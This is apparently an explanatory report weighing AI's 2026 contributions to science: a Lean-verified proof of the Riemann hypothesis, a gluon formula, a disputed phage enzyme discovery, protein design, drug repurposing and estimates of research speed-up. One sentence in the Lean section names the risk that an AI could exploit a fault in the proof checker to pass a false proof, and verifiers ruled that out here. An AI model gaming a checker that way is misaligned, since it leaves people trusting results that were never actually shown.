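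### How computers checked 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof without an ordinary paper, publishing only a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files.

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. To prove in Lean that two even numbers always add up to an even number, one first needs a definition, such as "a number is even if it is twice some whole number." If the two numbers are 2j and 2k, the proof has to supply the whole number j + k and justify that 2j + 2k equals 2(j + k) using rules of arithmetic already proved. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows, no matter how clumsy the steps are or whether a person or an LLM wrote them.

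Mathematicians have built a shared library called Mathlib so that they don't have to start from the rules of arithmetic each time. Once someone adds a definition or theorem, everyone can use it, so Lean becomes quicker to work with as the library grows, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

A proof can pass the kernel and still fail to show what its author says. The most obvious danger is a badly written statement. If the definition of the zeta function were wrong, for example, a valid Lean proof could be about the wrong function. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) listed other problems. A proof might depend on an additional axiom, an assumption that nobody has proved. It might start from assumptions that contradict each other, which would make it possible to prove anything. Or an AI might exploit a fault in Lean itself.

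Volunteers spent the day after the announcement ruling these out for the Riemann proof, and published their findings in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The statement was already in Mathlib, where number theorists had examined it, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. They then ran several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, on an exported copy of the proof that could not run hidden malicious code. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they can never accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

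Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, checked the results separately. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel checked all 1,484,729 declarations (definitions and theorems) that the results rely on and found no errors.

These checks make an error extremely unlikely because, as Williams points out, the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. Aaronson also noted that no AI result verified in Lean had yet been withdrawn, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *黎曼猜想同日迎来两份证明* (2026).

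A rival proof shows how much harder it is to verify a proof without Lean. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released a 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked on the generalized hypothesis for 12 years without AI. With help from AI models, several mathematicians soon found problems in the draft, and Vakil said these would need to be resolved before anyone could accept the proof (IANS, 2026).

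### Why nobody can read the proof yet

Alpöge said that a version of the proof in ordinary mathematical language ran to about 60,000 pages, and admitted that his earlier figure of more than 250,000 was a joke, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. At ten minutes a page and eight hours a day, reading it would take about five working years.

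But formal proofs are long even when the mathematics is familiar. In September Anthropic announced that Claude had translated Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, according to Money Today (2026). Wiles's paper has 129 pages, and the Lean version has 13 million lines, or about 100,000 per page. Much of the extra length must come from earlier results that Wiles could cite. So the size of the Riemann proof doesn't show that its ideas are too complicated to understand.

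On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original's length. There is also a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. Rubinstein's checks of the short edition finished on 26 November, and all six kernels accepted it.

Understanding is taking longer. Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini to help write a guide for people who know classical number theory. The 265-page draft of 22 November derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, the limit on the count of primes described above. It reduces that inequality to 13 simpler hypotheses, none of which it fully proves. On 2 December Olga Holtz posted her own short derivation, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026). According to its abstract, it also leaves out the crucial arithmetic bound.

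People can therefore see how the hypothesis follows from the bound, but nobody has yet written a readable account of why the bound is true. Williams quotes Tao as saying in March that mathematicians prize problems like this one because a solution should require a new kind of mathematics, or a new connection between existing kinds. It will be hard to say whether Claude found either until people understand the proof of the bound, which is the hard part. In January OpenAI said that inventing a new kind of mathematics was beyond the models of the time, and this proof is the best candidate so far for a counterexample.

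### Digesting the October release

The Riemann proof was the most extreme case of a problem mathematicians already had. By Williams's count, OpenAI had released 706 significant results at once on 6 October, an event mathematicians call "The Drop."

Two of the papers are about the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how much space one needs to turn a needle in every direction. Hong Wang won a Fields Medal in 2026 largely for proving the standard three-dimensional version with Joshua Zahl. OpenAI's release included proofs of a stronger statement in three dimensions and of a version in four, according to Quanta Magazine. The two papers are dated 23 and 24 September, and the release contained hundreds of others. Specialists could have spent months on either of the two.

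Landymore describes the proofs in the release as incomprehensible and impractically long, much like the one for Riemann. Tao responded with a community project to revise the write-ups.

In the companion paper on unit distance, Alon and eight other leading mathematicians revised the proof. They replaced many primes with one, found a simpler sequence of fields, identified which ideas were old, and explained why the construction works. Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, asked whether the result had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem and gave "a moderated yes." If each of the October results needed nine people, the job would require more than 6,000. Most will need fewer, and AI can help with the rewriting, but explanations have fallen behind the proofs because they take so much work.

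The students behind the Caltech contest reached a similar conclusion. Tao and Sergei Gukov, a Caltech professor, got the organizers talking to their critics, and together they changed the purpose of the event from solving open problems to finding new proofs of old results. One organizer began collecting long, hard-to-understand proofs, including one that fills an entire 1963 issue of a journal. Under the new format, teams work for 40 hours, and some then spend two months revising their results with mentors. The organizers planned to hold the contest in mid-November.

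### What mathematicians could do with public models

OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes took an unreleased model, 10,000 agents and several million dollars, so a professor with a university budget could not have repeated it. Nor could the professor have repeated most of the year's other famous results, at least when they appeared. These results are good evidence of what AI can do, but OpenAI's success in September didn't immediately change how mathematicians elsewhere worked.

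The evidence from public models is less dramatic. GPT-5.2 Pro was available to paying users when it solved the Erdős problem in January. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a multi-agent system that worked on the unit distance problem using Gemini 3.1 Pro, also a public model, without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, the system produced a 22-page draft with the same central design as OpenAI's solution. The researchers ran it after OpenAI's announcement, so they knew the problem was worth the effort. Even so, a public model with the right supporting software came close to repeating a result that had required an unreleased model a few months earlier.

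Buckmaster is the best example of an academic doing major work with AI, although his collaborator, Alpöge, worked at Anthropic. They used models from several companies, and Buckmaster said progress was slow for most of a year. He described the first LLM-generated proof Alpöge sent him as "the most horrendous I have ever read." They eventually released three papers, one of which he called "AI slop." AI let them publish sooner, but they had wanted more time to write the work up properly.

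Martínez-Zoroa, who hadn't used AI much, told Quanta Magazine that until recently it hadn't fitted well with the way he worked. The method he and Córdoba developed made the solution possible, but others finished it first. "It would have been nice to do this ourselves," he said, adding that he would have to adapt. Few mathematicians will ever compete with 10,000 agents, so his experience is weak evidence about the profession generally.

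Ordinary uses of AI may matter more for the forecast. Rubinstein had Claude Code run his checks on the university's own servers and published the scripts so that anyone could repeat the checks. The mathematicians who found problems in Masullo's draft used AI to examine hundreds of pages within hours. This is skilled work that used to take experts much longer, though none of it produced a famous theorem.

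The results help with one part of the share-of-work test. In 2026, AI clearly did most of the core work in some leading mathematics groups, since models found the main arguments for the unit distance and Navier–Stokes results and much of the argument for the Riemann result. Judging by the disclosures in their preprints, AI did a far smaller share of the core work for most mathematicians.

Weil was too cautious about groundbreaking discoveries. Less than four months after his interview, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that had stood for 80 years.

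## Results in physics, biology, chemistry and medicine

Outside mathematics, AI's results in 2026 were much closer to what Weil had predicted. LLMs found a new formula in particle physics, designed proteins that worked in laboratory tests and identified an unexplained pattern in the DNA of viruses. This is the sort of work that scientists publish, though it doesn't compare with proving the Riemann hypothesis. It is harder to be confident that AI deserves the credit for these results, partly because no program can check a claim about a virus the way Lean checks a proof. Some of the findings that journals published in 2026 were made in 2025 or earlier.

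### A formula for gluons

Weil was one of five co-authors on a physics preprint that OpenAI announced on 13 February, less than three weeks after his interview appeared. The preprint, *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026), concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. It showed that a kind of gluon interaction that physicists had often presumed impossible can occur in theory.

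To predict the outcome of a collision, physicists calculate a scattering amplitude, which gives the probability that certain incoming particles will produce certain outgoing ones. Each gluon has a helicity, plus or minus, which describes the orientation of its spin. The preprint covers "tree-level" amplitudes for one minus gluon and any number of plus gluons, meaning that the calculation uses only the simplest diagrams of how the particles interact.

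The usual argument that these amplitudes are zero works by counting. Each gluon has a polarization vector, which represents its helicity, and the calculation combines all n vectors into a single number. Each vector is multiplied either by another polarization vector or by a particle's momentum. Physicists have some freedom in how they write the vectors, and with only one minus gluon they can write them so that the product of any two is zero. Every vector must then be multiplied by a separate momentum, but a tree diagram contributes at most n − 2 momenta. That leaves at least two vectors to multiply together, so the amplitude is zero.

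This argument fails if the gluons line up in a particular way. Physicists can split the momentum of a massless particle into two factors called spinors. If the first spinor points the same way for every gluon but the second does not, writing the polarization vectors in the convenient form means dividing by zero, and the amplitude may not be zero. Guevara and colleagues call this arrangement "half-collinear." No collider could produce it, because in ordinary spacetime lining up the first spinors also lines up the second. It requires either momenta that are complex numbers or a hypothetical spacetime with two dimensions of time. Theorists are still interested because simple formulas for amplitudes have often revealed structure in the theory that is hard to see in the diagrams.

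The next task was to find out what the amplitude was. The human authors worked out the cases up to six gluons by hand. For four gluons, once the standard factors are set aside, it is

A = ½(s₂₃s₄₁ + s₁₂s₃₄)

where each s is +1 or −1, depending on the momenta of the two gluons in its label. The expression for five gluons has eight terms and the one for six has 32. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro greatly simplified these expressions for the case in which one minus gluon decays into several plus gluons. It then spotted a pattern and guessed a formula for any number of them. The formula is a product of n − 2 simple factors, and its value is always +1, −1 or 0.

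An internal OpenAI model spent about 12 hours on the problem, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The authors then checked the formula by hand with the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard method that builds amplitudes for many gluons from amplitudes for fewer. They also confirmed that it has several properties any such amplitude must have, such as changing in the right way as the energy of one gluon goes to zero.

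AI therefore supplied the formula and the proof, while people supplied the problem, the worked examples and the checks. The suspicion that the amplitude might not always vanish predates the preprint, which *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* (2026) describes as confirming an earlier conjecture. Andrew Strominger of Harvard, one of the preprint's authors, had stalled on the problem before he tried AI, according to the Harvard Gazette (2026). He recalled feeling at one point that he was "working with a creative person," but added that this was "all psychological."

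OpenAI published praise from two outside physicists. One, Nima Arkani-Hamed of the Institute for Advanced Study, had been curious about these interactions for about fifteen years. He said that finding simple formulas had always been "fiddly" and that he had long suspected computers could do it. He was praising an excellent pattern finder, and that description seems about right. OpenAI chose which comments to publish, so a competitor's agreement is more telling. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) called the formula "a genuinely new result" but asked how far the method would generalize. OpenAI said GPT-5.2 had already helped extend the result to gravitons, the hypothetical particles that carry gravity.

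This paper counts toward the share-of-work test under the standard set for mathematics, where a proof counts if AI finds the argument. It is also about as close to mathematics as physics gets, because nobody had to build anything or wait for data, and a person could confirm the answer by hand.

### Oppenheim's objection to an earlier paper

A few weeks before Weil's forecast, a similar collaboration had run into trouble. The physicist Steve Hsu published a paper in *Physics Letters B* whose main idea came from GPT-5. Hsu wrote in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* that he believed it was the first such research article in theoretical physics. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped publicize the *Physics Letters B* paper.

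The paper is about whether quantum mechanics could be nonlinear. In the standard theory, letting two quantum states evolve separately and then adding them gives the same result as adding them first and letting the sum evolve. This isn't true in a nonlinear theory, because how a state changes depends on the state itself. Such theories tend to allow signals faster than light, which relativity forbids. But in 2021 the physicists Kaplan and Rajendran proposed a version that they said avoided this problem. Kajuri writes in *AI's First Physics Paper* that Hsu was looking for a criterion that could rule out theories like theirs.

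GPT-5's criterion was based on a reasonable requirement. Observers moving at different speeds divide spacetime into successive moments differently, and a theory compatible with relativity has to give the same physics whichever division is used. The proposed equations were supposed to show when a nonlinear theory fails this requirement.

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, argued in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the criterion detects whether a theory's Hamiltonian is local, regardless of whether the theory is nonlinear. The Hamiltonian is the part of a theory that governs how a system changes over time, and local roughly means that what happens at a place depends only on what is there. Oppenheim also pointed out that Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had identified the right criterion 35 years earlier.

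This kind of error is easy to miss. The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea* reports that Hsu had one model propose ideas and a second check them, and that he warned AI was like a "brilliant but unreliable genius" whose mistakes could get past experts. The journal's referees accepted the paper. Oppenheim's blog post, superposer (2025), *We are in the era of Science Slop*, originally complained that the paper answered a question physicists had already settled. He added the more serious objection only after looking more closely.

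A formal proof might not have helped because, as with the Riemann proof, somebody would still have had to check that it answered the right question. The gluon result was safer because the physicists knew exactly which quantity they wanted and had worked out four cases by hand, from three gluons to six, before GPT-5.2 guessed anything. Hsu's paper and Oppenheim's reply both date from 2025, so neither counts for or against the forecast. But the episode is a good reason not to count AI-assisted papers as results just because a journal has accepted them.

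### A strange pattern in viral DNA

The best-known AI result in biology came from Anthropic, which revealed in September that it had been running a laboratory since the spring. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported a find in the DNA of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. CRISPR is a bacterial defense against phages. It keeps short guide sequences in a long array of repeats, and the guides direct an enzyme to the DNA it should cut. Biologists turned CRISPR into a gene-editing tool, so similar systems attract attention.

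Anthropic's scientists gave Claude Mythos 5 a single research brief, to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents had a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins to search. Constantin (2026) explains in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that one agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. In 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, they collected about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read.

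An agent made the important find while following a side path. It was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme when it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye." Before reporting the pattern, it counted the repeats and searched known systems and published papers for anything similar. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene beside it and an array of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats. Only a few known systems have all these features, and each can cut, copy or paste DNA.

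ART may do none of those things. Anthropic's laboratory tests showed that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data on one phage, these made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. A virus would be unlikely to make so much of something useless, but the RNAs' function is unknown. The scientists had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs. ART also lacks the *cas* genes found near CRISPR arrays.

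Anthropic said that people's involvement "was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work." Its technical report gives them a larger role, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). The search ran without human intervention, but in the next phase "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code." Dario Amodei said that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely." Other researchers had already identified the enzyme, so the new parts were the array and the partner gene.

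Biologists disagreed about how important this work was. Feng Zhang of MIT and the Broad Institute, a pioneer of CRISPR, reviewed it for Anthropic and called it "genuinely intriguing." But another biologist argued in a viral post, later endorsed by the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery is working out what it does. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that the magazine concluded the agents had helped with laboratory grunt work but had not made a discovery.

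That seems slightly harsh. Biologists noticed the CRISPR repeats in 1987 but didn't show experimentally what they were for until 2007. Few people would now call the first observation worthless, but nobody could have known its value in 1987. ART is a promising lead, and December 2026 is too early to call it more than that.

### The dispute over credit

Within days of the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team already knew about the pattern. He had come across the enzymes in 2022 in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes, and the team had nicknamed them "jumbotrons." They had known about the repeats for more than a year but had not published anything.

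The team had also shared this unpublished work with Claude. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a republished New York Times story, reported that Mestre doubted Claude had made the discovery independently. He had kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account, and worried that Anthropic had used this material to train later models.

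Anthropic replied that it knew of no previously published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. By October Mestre was more cautious. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), he told CNN that the two groups had made "essentially the same finding," but he did not accuse Anthropic of taking his work deliberately and said he could not show that it had. He thought it more likely that existing knowledge and human direction had played a larger part in guiding the search than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

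Nobody outside the two groups can settle this while the Copenhagen work remains unpublished. The claim of priority is plausible, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, gave it some support when he told the New York Times that "many of us know about these systems." There is no public evidence that Claude learned of the pattern from Mestre's conversations, which is the more serious worry.

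If Mestre is right about priority, the finding is less new but more likely to be real, because two groups would have seen the same thing. Agents would also have taken less than a day to observe what specialists had observed during a long project. That comparison favors the agents, since the specialists were studying the enzymes rather than trying to find repeats quickly. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said that such systems are "really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts," and that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists. An ordinary lab with the same model might have received the same 19 reports and not known which one to follow up.

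The dispute could slow adoption. Mestre said he would stop using Claude, and other scientists may hesitate to discuss unpublished ideas with it now that its maker competes with them in the laboratory.

### Proteins designed by Claude

Anthropic had stronger experimental evidence for its work on protein design. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, the company asked two of its models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, to design binders, small proteins that latch onto a chosen target. Many modern drugs work by binding to a protein this way. Two outside companies made and tested Claude's designs, which included working binders for 14 of 15 targets.

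The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* explains that Claude chose where on each target to bind, ran existing open-source models that design and fold proteins, and screened the resulting candidates. Protein engineers have traditionally needed months to do this for one target. An LLM that can choose and operate these specialized models is doing a large part of the engineer's job, although it depends on tools that other people spent years developing.

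In one arrangement, Claude worked on all the targets in a single session of up to 48 hours, with up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. That is equivalent to about 260 chips running continuously for two days, far more than most academic labs have.

A model could have done well by reproducing published binders, so Anthropic required Claude to check that its designs were original. Anthropic also included two recent targets from competitions run by Adaptyv Bio, one of the companies that did the testing, so that there would be no record of earlier successes for Claude to copy.

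Adaptyv Bio concluded that the models had "expert level skill at protein design" and matched or exceeded human experts on many tasks. The company sells testing to people who design proteins with AI, which gives it some stake in the result. But it and Anthropic released the sequences and experimental data, so anyone with a suitable laboratory can make the proteins and test whether they bind.

Adaptyv's laboratory is close to the robotic labs Weil proposed. A designer, human or AI, submits protein sequences through a website or directly from a program. Automated stations then run the same kind of experiment many times, replacing a scientist who would pipette samples into tubes one by one. This works because testing whether a protein binds is a standard procedure. Adaptyv could not have run the neuroscientist's experiment, which involved months of training rats.

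Within biology, the comparison with software is most convincing for protein design. The design work happens on a computer, as programming does, and a routine test shows whether the result works. The test doesn't show whether a binder would make a useful drug, which would also have to reach the right tissue, stay intact in the body and do no harm.

Anthropic's lab also reported the first three-dimensional structure of a vault particle from a prokaryote (a cell without a nucleus, such as a bacterium). Vaults are large, hollow particles made mostly of protein. Anthropic said Claude had helped at every step, which makes this a better example of ordinary scientific assistance than of a discovery by AI.

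### Drug ideas from Co-Scientist and Robin

Two other AI systems suggested new uses for existing drugs, and laboratory tests supported the suggestions in both cases. Google's Co-Scientist, a group of agents based on Gemini, worked on liver fibrosis, the scarring that builds up in a damaged liver. Few treatments exist, partly because laboratory animals and simple cell cultures are poor models of the human disease.

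The researchers asked Co-Scientist for epigenetic changes that might drive the scarring, and for drugs that act on them. Epigenetic changes alter how a cell packages and reads its DNA without altering the DNA sequence. Experts then picked three of the system's highest-ranked hypotheses to test experimentally, according to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*.

Guan, Inchai and colleagues tested the drugs on organoids, tiny pieces of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. *AI-assisted Drug Re-purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (2025) reported on 14 drugs, and two of the three that Co-Scientist had recommended reduced fibrosis. The later journal version, *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, covered 25 drugs. Five of them worked, including two of Co-Scientist's and three already known to act against fibrosis. The known drugs are a useful comparison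 because they had an effect in the same test as the AI's choices.

One of Co-Scientist's successes was vorinostat, which American regulators had already approved to treat a cancer. TGFβ, a signaling protein that promotes scarring, changes the way liver cells package their DNA, and vorinostat reduced these changes by 91%. It also encouraged the regrowth of normal liver cells. Doctors know a good deal about vorinostat's safety, which would make a trial easier to start, but these experiments did not involve patients. Two successes out of three is also a very small sample, and one more failure would have made the study look much less impressive.

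Robin, built by the nonprofit FutureHouse, handled more of the research process. It looked for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of vision loss in older people. A layer of cells behind the retina swallows and digests waste from the light-sensitive cells in front of it. Robin's literature-search agents proposed boosting this cleaning with ROCK inhibitors, drugs that block certain enzymes. People ran the experiments, and another agent analyzed the data and helped choose what to test next.

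*Robin* (2025) reports that ripasudil was the best drug they tested. Robin then suggested a follow-up experiment to see which genes the treatment affected, and the results pointed to ABCA1, a gene that helps cells get rid of cholesterol. Scientists had already proposed ROCK inhibitors for the "wet" form of the disease and for other retinal disorders, but FutureHouse says Robin was the first to propose them for the dry form on these grounds. FutureHouse's description of Robin as "synthesizing insights already present in the scientific literature" closely resembles Weil's hope that models which have read everything will find connections that people miss.

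Both studies are still weak evidence about 2026, because their preprints appeared in May 2025, eight months before Weil's forecast. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) cites both systems as 2026 publications, so anyone counting papers by year would place them after the forecast. They belong with the "proof points" that Weil said in January science already had.

### Counting medical results by year

Dates matter even more in medicine, because testing a treatment on people takes years. Rentosertib is one of the furthest-developed drugs for which AI both identified the biological target and designed the molecule. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) reported in *Nature Medicine* on a trial of the drug in 71 patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 milliliters more air on average, while those on a placebo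 lost 20.3 milliliters. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so a larger trial would have to confirm the benefit. Insilico Medicine had chosen the molecule by early 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so even if rentosertib becomes a standard treatment, its success would be almost no evidence of how LLMs changed science in 2026.

The same problem affects what may be the best-tested medical use of AI to appear during the year. In January, Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results of a Swedish breast cancer screening trial in *The Lancet*. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read by radiologists with or without AI. In the AI group, software scored each image for signs of cancer. One radiologist read the images with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. In the other group, two radiologists read every image.

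Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and raised no more false alarms. In interim results, AI had cut their reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A randomized trial compared people working with and without AI on a task that matters to patients, and those with AI did more with less effort. This is far better evidence than anyone has for Co-Scientist or ART. If the forecast had been about AI in general, the trial would be one of the strongest points in its favor.

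Weil's forecast was about LLMs, but this trial tested specialized software for reading mammograms. Women began joining the trial in 2021. Radiologists used the software to screen patients, which is medical care rather than research. *The Lancet* published the results in the same month as Weil's forecast, but they would have been the same without ChatGPT.

Counting results by year can also make AI look less useful than it is. If vorinostat helps people with liver fibrosis, the trial that proves it will come out well after 2026, and so will any drug that begins as one of Claude's binders. The medical results available in December 2026 mostly reflect what AI could do several years earlier, so a one-year forecast is hardest to judge in medicine.

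## Whether research went faster

Weil's forecast was about the quality and pace of scientists' thinking, so adoption matters only if research gets better or faster as a result. Discovery sped up in 2026 in mathematics and in the search for software flaws. Nobody has shown a comparable change in the rest of science, where even saving a lot of time on desk work would probably lead to a much smaller gain in finished research.

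### Why a faster step need not mean a faster project

Suppose a biology project takes 100 working days. The biologist spends 40 of them reading, writing code and analyzing data, and the other 60 growing cells and running experiments. If AI makes the desk work five times as fast, it takes 8 days. The experiments still take 60, so the whole project takes 68 days, and the biologist can finish about 1.47 times as many projects in the same period.

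The general formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is

S = 1/((1−p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of a project's time that AI affects, s is the speed-up of that share, and S is the speed-up of the whole project. The share AI doesn't affect is 1−p, and p/s is the time the affected share takes after the speed-up. For the biologist, p = 0.4 and s = 5, so S = 1.47. In a more computational field, AI might affect 80% of the work, and the same fivefold speed-up would make the project 2.78 times as fast. These values are illustrative assumptions, since nobody has measured p and s across science.

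Each further increase in the AI's speed saves less time. Even if the AI did the biologist's desk work instantly, the project would still take 60 days, a speedup of only 1.67 times.

The same reasoning applies to the nearly seven hours a week that scientists in Google's survey said AI saved them. Assuming a 45-hour week, work that used to take 45 hours would now take 38. If scientists spent all the saved time on equally productive research, they could produce at most about 1.18 times as much (45/38). Seven hours is about 16% of the week, slightly less than the fifth that the pace test requires.

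Amdahl's law gives a smaller gain than the formula Kwa used for AI researchers, because it assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of each kind of work. For a biologist who spends a tenth of the time on code and writes it eight times as fast, Kwa's formula gives a gain of 23% and Amdahl's gives 10%. The true gain is probably between the two, since extra analysis can sometimes make up for a missing experiment but often can't.

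Both formulas leave out the time people spend checking the AI's work. If checking took the biologist ten days, the project would last 78 days and the speedup would fall from 1.47 to 1.28 times.

AI could also shorten the experimental work by suggesting better experiments, so that fewer fail. If it saved the biologist a third of the 60 days, the project would take 48 days and the speedup would rise to 2.08 times, more than the biologist could get from instant desk work alone. The speedup therefore depends heavily on whether AI can tell which ideas are worth testing.

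### Cheap ideas and expensive tests

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (July 2026), an essay based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes the slow part of research as a "validation bottleneck." Agents can propose hypotheses and search through huge numbers of candidate solutions, so ideas have become abundant and fairly easy to produce, but testing them is still slow. For example, an agent can propose a gene that might reverse aging in cells, but it can't determine whether the idea works. Google DeepMind thinks the gap between proposing and testing is widening in most fields.

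Part of the problem is physical. Many scientists already struggle to get enough time in the facilities they need, and more ideas mean more competition for that time. Robotic labs are still too expensive and limited to help much, and even automated experiments take time because cells have to grow and chemical reactions have to finish. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million toward a national network of these labs, which may help in later years but came too late to do much for research in 2026.

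Peer review is also under strain because scientists are using AI to write more papers and grant applications, which other scientists have to judge. Reviewers could once treat clear writing as a rough sign of careful thought, but an LLM can now make any proposal read clearly. Britain's Medical Research Council has gone back to interviewing shortlisted applicants, so it learns more about them, but the interviews take up more of everyone's time.

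Mathematics and computer science are exceptions because a computer can do much of the checking, for example by verifying a formal proof. Even there, people have to understand the result. Thang Luong, who led the work on Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia, expects "proof indigestion" as AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them.

Google DeepMind has an interest in describing ideas as plentiful, because it makes the agents that produce them and wants governments to pay for access to those agents. But it also acknowledges in the essay that its products leave the most expensive part of research largely undone, which does not help it sell them. Stanford HAI also found the same gap across the sciences in 2025, and pointed out that scientists are unlikely to pay for an experiment on an AI's hypothesis unless they have good reason to expect a finding.

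### Whether AI can pick the right ideas

Google DeepMind has two encouraging examples. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before publishing the answer, he gave the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five explanations, with the team's answer ranked first. In the liver fibrosis research, Gary Peltz of Stanford drew on decades of expertise to choose two drugs, and neither helped, but two of the three that Co-Scientist proposed did.

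AI would save scientists many failed experiments if results like these were typical, but a company picked them to illustrate its own product, and work on both began before 2026. Even if Penadés's team had received the hypothesis on the first day, they would still have had to prove it.

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study from the University of Chicago, is less encouraging. The researchers started with 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and used a model to separate each preprint's research question and background from its hypotheses. They then gave only the question and background to 26 LLMs and asked for new hypotheses. Each preprint's authors received five of these and rated them for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and how willing they would be to adopt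 them. A total of 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

Most of the LLMs were from 2024 to mid-2025, including GPT-4o, o1, o3, o4-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Only five of the 26 were ordinary reasoning models. So although the study came out in 2026, it describes roughly what AI could do before Weil's forecast.

On average, scientists rated the ideas near the middle of the scale. Models without reasoning tended to propose much the same ideas as one another, while reasoning models proposed a wider range. Every model was less likely than the human authors to propose a null hypothesis, such as a drug having no effect on a disease. People seldom propose null hypotheses either, although these can stop others from pursuing a dead end.

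AI was bad at judging the ideas, which is the most important result for the pace of research. Bao and colleagues gave three models the same instructions as the scientists and compared the ratings. No model's correlation with the scientists exceeded 0.35 on any of the qualities, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. The models gave nearly everything similar, fairly good marks. A lab with a hundred AI hypotheses and money to test three could not have relied on these models to choose.

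This may be easier to fix than the shortage of laboratories. Bao and colleagues trained a small model on the scientists' ratings, and in biology it identified the more novel of two ideas 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study measured only the scientists' opinions, since nobody tested the hypotheses. Scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, so they may have rejected some good ones.

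### A climate report in 46 hours

Summarizing what a field knows should benefit more from AI, because it is almost entirely reading, writing and discussion. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial run with 13 climate scientists over five weeks in November and December 2025. The subject was the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of ocean currents that carries heat across the Atlantic, and whether it might collapse.

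Google's Gemini drafted an outline, which the scientists corrected. It then drafted each section from published papers, and they revised the text through 104 versions, sometimes by hand but more often by telling Gemini what to change. The finished report had about 8,000 words. The software recorded 46 hours and 33 minutes of work, and the scientists estimated that a comparable task would normally take 100 to 200 hours or more. By that estimate, they worked between two and four times as fast.

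The estimate is the weak point because no second group wrote the same report without AI. When Buck and colleagues asked the 13 scientists directly about the speed-up, 54% said two to three times and 31% said more than ten. A tenfold gain would mean the report would have taken over 465 hours without AI, which is hard to reconcile with the group's other answers. The recorded time also left out any work outside the software, and the organizers had already collected about 1,660 papers on the subject. Two of the scientists thought the result still needed work.

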